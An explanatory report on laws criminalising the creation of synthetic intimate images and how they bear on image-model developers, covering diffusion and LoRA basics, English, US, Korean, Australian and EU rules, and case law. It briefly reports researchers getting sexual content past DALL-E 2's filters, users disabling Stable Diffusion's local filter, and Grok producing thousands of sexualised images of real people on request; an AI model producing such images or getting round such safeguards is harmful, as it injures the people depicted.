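# What laws against creating synthetic intimate images require of image models

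## How synthetic intimate images are made, and where a safeguard can sit

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. This section covers synthetic images, which software generates, usually from an ordinary photograph or a written description. The person shown may never have undressed in front of a camera. The press often calls these images deepfake pornography, a phrase that activists reject because, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), "pornography" falsely implies consent.

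For years the law mostly applied to people who shared synthetic intimate images. Since 2025, several legal systems have also punished making one, even if nobody else ever sees it, and some prohibit the software too. These rules affect everyone who builds, releases, adapts or runs an image model. What each of them can do to prevent such an image depends on how the model makes it and whose computer the model runs on.

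### From noise to picture

Most of the models in question are diffusion models, which learn to separate a picture from random noise. During training the developer takes a captioned picture, mixes noise into it, and has a neural network estimate what the noise was. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field, write the mixing step as

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

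Here z₀ is the clean picture in compressed form, ε is the noise, and αₜ sets the proportions of each at step t. When αₜ is close to 1, the picture is nearly intact, and when it is close to 0, almost only noise remains. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate of the noise and the noise actually added. The network improves at generating whatever the training pictures contain, including nudes, because this goal makes no distinction by subject matter.

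Generation runs the process backwards. *What the DAAM* (2022), a study of how words steer the image model Stable Diffusion, sets out the sequence:

1. A text encoder turns the words of the request (the prompt) into lists of numbers.
2. The program fills a small grid with random noise.
3. The denoiser, the large network at the centre of the system, estimates the noise in the grid and removes some of it, then repeats this many times. On each pass it also takes in the encoded prompt, which pulls the emerging picture towards the description.
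4. A decoder expands the finished grid into a full-size image.

The small grid reduced the computation the method needs. Earlier diffusion models worked on every pixel, and training the strongest of them took between 150 and 1,000 days of processor time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained a separate network to compress and restore pictures, then ran the diffusion on the compressed version. If each side shrinks by a factor of eight, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process. The same paper introduced the use of cross-attention to guide the denoiser with the text.

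An image model stores everything it has learned in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has 1.1 billion of them, learned from five billion captioned images. At two bytes each, they take up about 2.2 gigabytes, which fits easily on a home computer. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Anyone who has the file can use the model's full abilities without further contact with the developer.

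### Starting from a photograph

An image editor takes a source photograph and a written instruction, and returns a changed photograph. It works much like an image generator with one more input. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the instruction and the source photograph stay fixed while the new image starts as noise and changes at every step. Both inputs therefore guide each step, with the photograph supplying the face, the pose and the room, and the instruction specifying what to change.

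Image generators and image editors have largely merged. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), an open system, one network generates images and switches to editing when given a reference photograph. A vision-language model, which handles text and images together, processes the request first. *VIBE* (2026) notes that many practical editors begin as text-to-image models and are then trained further to edit. Its own editor was trained on about 15 million triplets and combines a language model of roughly two billion parameters with an image model of 1.6 billion, so editors can also be small.

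For intimate images, generating and editing differ greatly. A generator that works only from text can depict a private individual only after someone has trained it on that person's face, but an editor can alter an existing photo of them without that training.

Image editors can undress people using the same basic operations as ordinary edits, so a developer can't simply leave that ability out. Zang and colleagues list these operations, which include changing an object's colour or material, and removing an object and filling the space behind it. A shop could use them to change the jacket in a catalogue photograph, and an abuser could use them to remove someone's clothes. The editor's ability to produce a convincing nude depends on what its model has learned about bodies, and the checks around the model determine whether it will do so on request.

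### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the harmless example of someone who trains a model further on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The same procedure can teach a model to generate a particular woman's face, or sexual content that its developer tried to keep out.

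Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights and leaves the user with a second file as big as the first. An adapter avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common kind, low-rank adaptation, for language models. A network stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

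B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their product is a correction of the same size as W₀. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size used in the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If B has two columns and A has two rows, together they hold 49,152. Across the whole of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then take up about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies. Users can swap adapters in and out of one base model, or add the correction permanently, in which case the model runs no slower than before.

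Hawkins and colleagues found that people who build models to depict real individuals mostly train LoRA adapters, using a small set of photographs and consumer-grade hardware. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that traces and removes child sexual abuse imagery, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) how this affects enforcement. The adapter files are small and work offline, and people who already have a copy can pass it on privately after a website has taken it down.

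### The chain from dataset to user

Few people who make these images have trained a model themselves. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, trace the supply chain for open-weight models. A developer gathers a dataset, trains a base model and publishes the weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Other people download the model, fine-tune it and upload the result, sometimes over several rounds. App makers then build a simple interface for an adapted model. Some of these apps are nudification tools, built or offered to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Users with some technical skill download the model directly. Because a few developers and hosting sites supply many modifiers, apps and users, Kamachee and colleagues treat development and hosting as the bottlenecks.

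Safeguards can act at different points between training a model and delivering an image. Dataset filtering removes certain images before the model learns from them. Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, and unlearning is the wider aim of making a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. A denoiser can only output an image, so a refusal in words has to come from the language model that reads the request, if there is one. A runtime filter is a separate program that checks the request or the finished image.

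| Point in the chain | Who controls it | Safeguards there | Once a user holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Dataset filtering | The gap in the model's knowledge comes with the download, but further training can fill it |
| Base model | Developer | Concept erasure, unlearning, refusal training | The changes come with the download, and the user can alter them |
| Adapted model or adapter | Whoever fine-tunes it | Only what that person chooses | The user can make or install another |
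| Hosting site | The platform | Upload rules, screening, removal | Removal does not reach copies already downloaded |
| App or online service | The operator | Runtime filters, accounts, logs, suspensions | Gone, or under the user's control |

The safeguards in the last two rows depend on someone controlling the user's access to the model, so they don't work when users run the model locally. The first two rows describe changes to the model's weights. These changes remain when the file is copied, but how much further training they can withstand has to be tested.

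### A hosted model and a model at home

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept the model on its own servers. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company filtered sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked finished images, required registration, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system as problems appeared. Researchers later got some sexual content past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

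Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with downloadable weights, a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. The filter was a separate component that users could disable on their own machines, and the company had no practical way to enforce the licence against people whose use it could not observe. The training data included a substantial amount of pornography, and people soon used adapted versions of the model for abuse. The two products differed in their training data as well as in where they ran, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to the abuse. The filter's failure is easier to explain, because it followed directly from users having control of the software.

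Each request to a hosted model passes through the operator's computers. The operator can read or refuse the request, inspect the image before returning it, keep a record for the police, and close the user's account. It can also fix or withdraw the model for every user at once. When someone runs a model on their own computer, nobody else can see or block their requests, and the developer cannot recall the model file.

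Offenders pay attention to this difference. IWF analysts found people on dark-web forums advising one another not to use cloud services to make child abuse images, citing surveillance, data retention and traceability. Some forums ban members who try. These users risk long prison sentences, so a teenager with a classmate's photograph may be less cautious. Offenders who avoid cloud services also accept lower image quality. IWF puts open models several months behind commercial systems and expects the gap to narrow.

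An operator that hosts an image model can control how it is used, but may choose not to. Most nudification tools are online services whose operators could see every photograph users upload, but blocking the requests would end their business. Pressure therefore has to come from the companies they depend on. An audit of 85 such sites by the publication Indicator, which Ding and colleagues cite, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them and Google provided sign-in to 53.

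### From face swaps to image editors

Faked nudes are older than generative AI, but making a good one in Photoshop took skill and hours of work. In December 2017 Reddit users began posting sexual images and videos of famous women made with face-swapping software. Their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many members moved to a dedicated site. The tools of that period were narrow and unreliable. Most relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Ding and colleagues report that one undressing program from 2019 could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

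The open image models released in 2022 widened the range of people who could be targeted. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion fell mainly on celebrities, whose faces the model could already generate. Within weeks, researchers had published a method for training it to reproduce a new face from a handful of photographs, so ordinary pictures such as school portraits or holiday snapshots were enough. Apps then removed the need for skill. In September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew over 24 million unique visitors, according to figures from the analysis firm Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues quote.

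With image editors, offenders no longer need to train or find an adapter for many purposes. IWF reports that some newer models produce a convincing likeness from one reference picture. General-purpose products can do this too. X's chatbot Grok produced thousands of sexualised images in December 2025. IWF also counted 3,443 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

### Who is affected

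Estimates of how many adults this has happened to depend on what the survey asks. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on a survey, led by RMIT University, of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. It found that 7% had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, a figure that covers threats to release an image as well as making and sharing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated such imagery of them. It adds that systematic data on prevalence remain limited.

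In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported the abuse, although women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. In studies of the material itself, however, most of the targets were women. Hawkins and colleagues examined about 2,000 adapted models built to depict real people and found that 96% targeted women. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, or one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men.

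Both results can be true, because they measure different things. A survey records only what victims know about and are willing to report, and it counts a private threat the same as a public image. Sexual extortion, which IWF says particularly targets teenage boys, may explain some of the figure for men if young men face it too. Audits of websites and model collections miss private threats, and audits of politicians cover people whom strangers already search for by name.

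The audits' headline numbers also need careful reading. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report that about one in six women in the European Parliament is depicted in such material or associated with it. Eight members, all women, had a manipulated image live online. Another 22 members appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait, so a visitor could make the image on the spot.

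IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512, with girls in 98% of the images where analysts recorded age and sex. Some of these images show children who do not exist, but many victims are real children who know about the images. A study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, cited by IWF, found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a notice on the Australian MP's website, reports a survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia. At least one in 25 had suffered online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a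 close friend who had. Report Remove, a British service through which under-18s can have sexual images of themselves taken down, has received 420 reports this year of pictures that the children believed to be faked or altered, against 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

All the counts of images depend on somebody finding them. The IWF says it cannot see much of the material, which is on offline devices or in encrypted exchanges. An image that someone generates at home and never shares will not appear in any audit, and can appear in a survey only if the victim learns of it.

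## Creating an image as an offence in itself

Since 6 February 2026, anyone in England and Wales who makes a synthetic intimate image of an adult without that person's consent commits a crime, even if they never share it. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created this offence by adding section 66E to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. It also added section 66F, which makes asking for such an image a separate crime.

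### Sections 66E and 66F

To convict someone under section 66E, a court has to find three things:

1. The defendant intentionally created a purported intimate image of another person.
2. That person did not consent to its creation.
3. The defendant did not reasonably believe that the person consented.

The defendant's motive doesn't matter. A purported intimate image is wholly or partly fabricated but looks like, or seems to contain, a photograph or film of the person. It must also appear to show an adult in an intimate state. If the person appears to be under 18, older laws on indecent images of children apply instead, and these already punish both making and possessing such images.

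Section 66D, which Parliament wrote for the earlier offence of sharing, defines an intimate state. The definition covers sexual acts, exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts (including when only underwear covers them), and using the toilet. It excludes anything of a kind ordinarily seen in public, except breastfeeding. An edit that puts a clothed woman into an ordinary bikini therefore probably falls outside the offence, even if she objects.

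Consent can be general or specific. Whether a belief in consent was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out, so a defendant who assumed a partner wouldn't mind is likely to be asked why they didn't check. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse also has a defence. The Act gives no examples, and the government must within two years publish a review of how the defence is working. A researcher can test an image editor on a consenting colleague's photograph without committing an offence, but would have to rely on this untried defence if they used a stranger's.

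Only magistrates' courts hear these cases. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term will rise to 51 weeks if a provision of a 2003 Act comes into force. The court can also take away the image and the device that holds it. Prosecutors normally have six months from the offence to bring a charge in a magistrates' court. For this offence they have three years, as long as they charge within six months of learning of sufficient evidence. The longer period matters for images that nobody else has seen, because police may find them only when searching a device for another reason.

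Section 66F carries the same penalties. It covers requests, in general or specific terms, whether made to a particular person or posted where others can read them. Accepting an offer or meeting its conditions, for instance by paying, counts as a request. A person can also commit the offence by asking for a particular detail to appear in an image that someone else may make. The recipient can be anywhere in the world, so a customer in Leeds who commissions a picture from a forum member abroad can still commit the offence.

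### Sharing, making and possessing

The older English offence, section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, has applied since 31 January 2024. It covers intentionally sharing, without that person's consent, a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state. More serious versions apply if the sharer meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Before section 66E, a man could make and keep fake nudes of his colleagues without committing any of these offences, and became liable when he shared one.

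For images of adults, US federal law still targets publication rather than creation. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, including what it calls a digital forgery, or to threaten to do so. It does not cover making a forgery without publishing it or threatening to. Where the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended harm, and the maximum sentence is two years. The Act also requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours.

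South Korea goes further than England. Its Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes used to punish making a sexual fake only if the maker meant to distribute it. In 2024 the National Assembly removed that condition and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. It also criminalised possessing, buying, storing or watching such material, with up to three years in prison.

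According to Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia's *What are Deepfake Sexual Images?*, Australia's federal offence covers only the distribution of synthetic intimate images, and only through a phone or internet service. New South Wales made creating them an offence with the *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025*, which added the words "creation or alteration" to offences that had covered recording. The Act also extended those offences to fake audio.

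American state laws differ, sometimes by a single word. Texas punishes a person who knowingly "produces or distributes" a sexual deepfake without the subject's consent. Its 2023 law covered only video, and a 2025 amendment added other media. California's 2024 law applies to someone who "creates and distributes" a realistic fake, so it does not cover making one without distributing it.

Section 66E does not cover possession. A House of Commons committee has called for an offence of possessing any non-consensual intimate image, real or synthetic. According to the New Law Journal, the committee was mainly concerned about websites. About 10% of these images stay online despite removal requests, often on sites based abroad, and the committee thought platforms would delete them only if possessing them were illegal.

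### Testing the definition

The offence of requesting an image under section 66F is complete once someone makes the request, even if nobody acts on it. The law is less clear when the request goes to software, because the section refers to requests that are directed to a person or that people can see, and a prompt typed into a private window may reach only a program. If the program produces the image, the user has probably committed the offence of creating it under section 66E. If the program refuses, there is no image, and the English law of criminal attempts generally doesn't cover offences that only magistrates can try. The user may then have committed no crime, unless a court treats the company that runs the model as the person who received the request. Someone who publicly asks a chatbot to undress a woman in a photograph, as users of X asked Grok to do, is more likely to have committed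 the section 66F offence, because anyone can read the post.

The offence is harder to apply to lookalikes. If someone describes a neighbour to an image generator in detail, without a name or a photograph, and gets a convincing likeness, section 66E covers the image, because the test is whether it appears to be a photograph of the neighbour, not how the maker achieved the resemblance. If the user wanted an invented person and the result happens to resemble a stranger, the offence seems to fail for lack of intention. Most disputes will probably fall between these cases, where the likeness is partial and the maker denies having had anyone in mind. The English statute doesn't specify who has to recognise the person. NSW Legislation is more exact: the image must either expressly purport to be a genuine depiction of an identifiable person, or resemble them so closely that a reasonable person who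 knew them would think it genuine.

A drawing falls outside section 66E unless it could pass for a photograph. This exempts pencil sketches, cartoons and anime, even if they are explicit and name the person shown. The result is odd for image models. Many can render the same scene as a photograph or a watercolour, so the user's choice of style can decide whether there has been a crime. Other laws make no such distinction. A US federal law on obscene depictions of minors, for example, expressly includes drawings. In a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the US Supreme Court to hear a case, the lawyers Hall and Carpenter describe a client convicted under that law over a hand-drawn cartoon that involved no real or real-looking person.

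Section 66E does not mention AI, so it also covers images edited by hand. Someone who uses Photoshop to put a colleague's face on a nude body commits the same offence as someone who uses a nudification app. There is an exception for edits to a real photograph of a person that add nothing intimate and nobody new. Brightening or cropping an existing nude photograph is therefore not creation, although sharing the result without consent would still be an offence.

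The offence is complete once the image exists, even if the maker deletes it immediately. Quick deletion may make the offence harder to prove, and it could support a defendant's claim that the software produced a nude they hadn't asked for. The Act also counts stored data as an image if software can convert it into one. A diffusion model's finished grid of numbers would seem to qualify even before the decoder has turned it into a visible picture, so never having opened the file would not by itself be a defence.

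### The case against a creation offence, and the reply

England adopted this law against the advice of the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends changes to the law. *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), which the Commission published after a consultation that drew 354 written responses, recommended making it a crime to share synthetic intimate images, or to threaten to, but not to make them. The report cited a nudification website that had received 38 million visits in eight months of 2021. The Commission accepted that making the images might be common and could cause similar harms to other forms of abuse. But on its evidence, most of the harm came from sharing images or threatening to share them.

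The full report gave further reasons, which Colette Allen sets out and disputes in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (2022). The Commission thought that a person who does not know about a fake suffers little or no harm from it. It distinguished this from secretly photographing someone, which it thought violates their privacy more tangibly, whether or not they find out. It then weighed the limited harm of making an image against the maker's freedom of expression, and concluded that a creation offence would disproportionately interfere with that freedom.

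The Commission also had a practical argument against punishing possession. People hold intimate images for many reasons, and may have received them with consent that has since lapsed. Someone who had forgotten an old backup could become a criminal, and the police could not act on every report. These objections apply less to creation, which takes a deliberate act.

Allen's reply locates the wrong in the act of making the image. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

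1. People have a right to decide who sees them as sexual beings.
2. A convincing fake presents its subject as a sexual being to whoever looks at it, including its maker.
3. Someone who makes one without consent takes that decision away from the subject.
4. This happens when the maker produces the image, whether or not the subject finds out or anyone else sees it.
5. Making the image therefore wrongs the subject even if the maker never shares it.

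A creation offence needs one more premise, that the wrong is serious enough to justify punishment and a limit on the maker's freedom.

The Commission's own reasoning supports the fourth step well. The Commission agreed, as almost everyone does, that a man who secretly films a neighbour in the shower wrongs her even if she never learns of it. So a victim's ignorance can't be what makes an unshared fake harmless. A defender of the Commission has to find another difference between the two cases, and the obvious one is that the film reveals the woman's body, whereas a fake reveals nothing about it. This reply is strong if the wrong is a breach of privacy, but much weaker if the wrong is using someone's likeness sexually against their will. That is why the first premise is about control over how others see a person and not about secrets.

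The second and third steps have a different problem. A man who imagines a colleague naked also presents her to himself as a sexual being without her consent, yet few people would say he wrongs her, let alone commits a crime. Allen answers that a deepfake requires more involvement from its maker than a fantasy does. That answer was more persuasive in 2022 than it is now, when an image editor needs only one photograph and a one-sentence prompt. A better answer is that a deepfake exists outside its maker's head, where other people can find it, copy it and believe it. Allen makes this point separately, arguing that a maker is responsible for the risk that someone will hack or leak the file.

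The argument from risk is easier to defend than the argument from autonomy, but it supports a narrower law. It is weak for an image that the maker deletes within seconds, which section 66E still punishes. It helps explain why the section exempts drawings, since a leaked cartoon will not convince an employer that the person in it posed for the picture. The autonomy argument gives no clear reason for that exemption. The statute seems to rest on both arguments without fully following either.

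Allen also accuses the Commission of inconsistency, because it rejected a creation offence for lack of harm yet recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in any intimate image case. This objection is weaker than it looks. The Commission made that recommendation because harm is hard to prove and because trying to prove it would deter victims from coming forward. A legislature can ban a kind of conduct for the harm it usually does without requiring proof in each case, as it does with speeding.

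Allen argues that the Commission considered only the maker's freedom of expression. Women who fear that someone will turn their pictures into pornography may post fewer of them, or leave social media. The research Allen cites concerns online abuse and the sharing of real images, so it doesn't show that unshared fakes have this effect. Although a woman can't react to a fake she doesn't know about, knowing that anyone who sees her photographs can legally make one may still deter her from posting.

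Parliament eventually sided with Allen. A private member's bill in the House of Lords, the *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill*, proposed an offence of creating or soliciting such images. The government planned to put its own version in a crime bill but, according to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, moved it to a data bill already before the Lords so that it would pass sooner. In January 2025, the minister, Lord Ponsonby, tabled amendments to that bill, the *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), which referred to a "purported sexual image". The final Act uses the broader word "intimate". The bill became law that summer, but the creation offence did not take effect until the following February. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin, attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok.

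The final text rejects the Commission's advice but borrows heavily from its proposals. The Commission had proposed a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, with a maximum sentence of six months and a defence of reasonable excuse that the accused would have to prove. Section 66E applies the same design to making an image. Parliament has since added section 66I, an offence covering the tools, under the heading *Purported intimate image generators*. Whether a ban on creation deters people who work offline is a separate question from whether what they do is wrong.

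### Private possession and the US Constitution

An American version of section 66E would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech, including sexual images. One exception is obscenity, a narrow class of sexual material that offends community standards and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Governments can ban the sale of obscene material, but *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) limits what they can do about it inside a home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in the defendant's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the state cannot dictate what people read or watch alone at home.

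The Court made an exception for images of real children. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it held that a state may ban possession of such images even at home, where the defendant had kept four photographs. Georgia had tried to protect the viewer's mind, while Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures. The photographs recorded their abuse, and the market for them rewarded the abusers. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that appeared to show minors, because the ban covered material that was not obscene and involved no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that covers only obscene depictions but applies even if the child does not exist.

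*United States v. Anderegg* applied these rulings to images made with a diffusion model. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to generate hundreds of realistic sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee wrote in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the case and that only the Supreme Court could change the rule they set.

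According to the full opinion, available as LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, and that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse material. They also said that generated images were becoming harder to tell from photographs, which made it harder to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. It had left room for the government to show a stronger link between virtual images and actual abuse, but the judges in *Anderegg* found that the government had repeated its old arguments instead of offering new evidence. They admitted to "some misgivings" about the result, and two of the three said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*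 (Calvert, 2026) argues that the decision shows the need for that guidance.

The ruling does not establish a right to possess fake nudes of real people. The government conceded that none of the images in the charges showed a real child, so the case had no identifiable victim. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court had expressly set aside altered pictures of real children, noting that they "implicate the interests of real children". Another federal appeals court, in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), upheld a conviction for possessing pornography onto which the defendant had put a grandchild's face. A state that punished the creation of synthetic images of real people could make a similar argument, because it would be protecting the person depicted rather than the viewer's morals.

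For adults that argument is weaker. *Osborne* relied on the abuse that produced the photographs and on the trade that encouraged it. An unshared fake of an adult involves neither, so the state would have to persuade a court that making the image is a serious wrong in itself, or that the risk of a leak justifies a ban. Many fake nudes would also not be legally obscene, because they show nudity without any sexual act. A law that targets them for what they depict would ordinarily need a compelling purpose and narrow drafting. The Take It Down Act is easier to defend than the Texas offence of producing an image, because the Act covers publication and, for forgeries of adults, also requires harm or an intention to cause it.

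*Anderegg* also leaves open whether the protection for keeping an image at home extends to making it there. Anyone who generates a picture on a laptop possesses it a moment later, so a right to possess it would mean little if the state could punish them for making it. But *Stanley* concerned a man who owned films, and the Supreme Court has never extended it to someone who made them. The charge that Anderegg produced the images is still pending.

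## What the law asks of those who make and release models

Creation offences apply to the person who makes a synthetic intimate image. In 2026 England and the European Union also introduced rules for the people who supply the software. The English tool offence, in force since 29 June, depends on the tool's purpose. The EU prohibition, which has applied since 2 December, also covers general-purpose image models whose developers never meant them to make such images, unless they have put adequate safeguards in place.

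### The English tool offence

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. Under the new section, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply "a thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the offence can cover a website, a downloadable model or a small adapter file. Fine-tuning a model would count as adapting it. The offence applies even if nobody paid for the tool or made an image with it. It does not cover possession, so someone who downloads a nudification model and leaves it on a hard drive has not broken this law.

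A generator is anything "for creating, or facilitating the creation of" purported intimate images of a person. This definition leaves out consent. An app for adults who want fake nudes of themselves is therefore a generator too, and its maker has to rely on a defence. A case has three stages:

1. The prosecution proves that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered the thing.
2. The prosecution proves that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant did so for use as a generator.
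3. The defendant can still avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make such images without consent.

Most arguments will probably be about the second stage. Because the test is what a reasonable person would think, developers can't avoid liability by claiming a different private intention, or by adding a disclaimer about artistic use to a site that advertises before-and-after pictures. A court can consider the tool's name, its advertising, the images its maker trained it on and what the maker knew about its users. The same test protects the makers of ordinary software. People can make fake nudes in Photoshop, but no reasonable person thinks Adobe sells it for that purpose. The case is harder when an editor built for general use becomes popular for undressing people. If the developer finds out and keeps supplying it unchanged, prosecutors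 could argue that the circumstances now indicate a different purpose. The Act leaves open whether the developer's knowledge alone is enough.

At the third stage, the defendant would normally have to show that the claim is more likely true than not. That is a lower standard than the prosecution has to meet, but "all reasonable steps" is demanding, because missing one cheap and effective precaution could defeat the defence. A website operator can check identities, screen uploads and close accounts, but someone who publishes a model's weights has to take every precaution before release. The Act doesn't specify whether keeping the weights private would be a reasonable step. If it is, few people who publish a generator's weights could use the defence.

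The offence carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison, compared with six months for making an image. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. Company directors who consent to the offence or connive in it are personally liable, and the offence also covers what British nationals and companies do abroad. Internet service providers have separate exemptions, including for some stored files.

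### Child abuse image-generators and lawful testing

Parliament treated tools for making child abuse images separately and more severely. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides for a new section 46A, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a thing intended for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence can also cover a tool that produces only drawings or cartoons, if they fall under the existing English ban on non-photographic abuse images.

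Taking all reasonable steps is not a defence under section 46A. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they prove that they received the tool without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing or supplying a tool has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Neither defence covers making or adapting a tool. The government's legislation website still marked the section as prospective on 28 July 2026, meaning Parliament had passed it but it was not yet in force. The older offences of making and possessing the images themselves applied in the meantime.

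These laws complicate safety testing, because the direct way to find out whether a model can produce child abuse images is to try to produce one, which is a crime. Sections 66I and 46A share three further defences, none of them specifically for researchers or developers. The first covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The second covers the security services, and the third covers the communications regulator Ofcom and people who assist it with online safety. A developer that tests its own model could argue that it was preventing crime, but would have to prove this in court.

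In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. A university researcher without authorisation has to test indirectly, for example by checking whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict sexual content, without combining the two.

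### Two routes to a ban in the EU

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as products, and its Article 5 lists the practices it bans outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added two. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material, unless national law recognises a right to make it. Recital 13, in the regulation's preamble, gives police work as an example of such a right. It also mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, when this is done to assess whether the system complies with the ban.

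The EU boundaries differ from the English ones. An editor that leaves a woman in her underwear can be a generator in England, where the definition of an intimate state includes underwear, but it falls outside point (ba) if the image shows no intimate parts or sexual activity. Seck and Maier (2026) noted in March, in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, that the proposed ban would therefore miss many of the images Grok made, such as those of women in bikinis. The EU is stricter on consent, since point (ba) requires specific consent to "that generation or manipulation", whereas English law accepts general consent.

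The ban applies to a provider, meaning whoever puts an AI system on the market, in either of two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, including in instructions and advertising. The provider of a nudification site marketed as a fashion tool therefore has a better argument under the Act than in England, where the test is what a reasonable person would think.

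The second situation needs no such purpose. It arises if all of these are true:

- The system's design, training, abilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- Users can get that output without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

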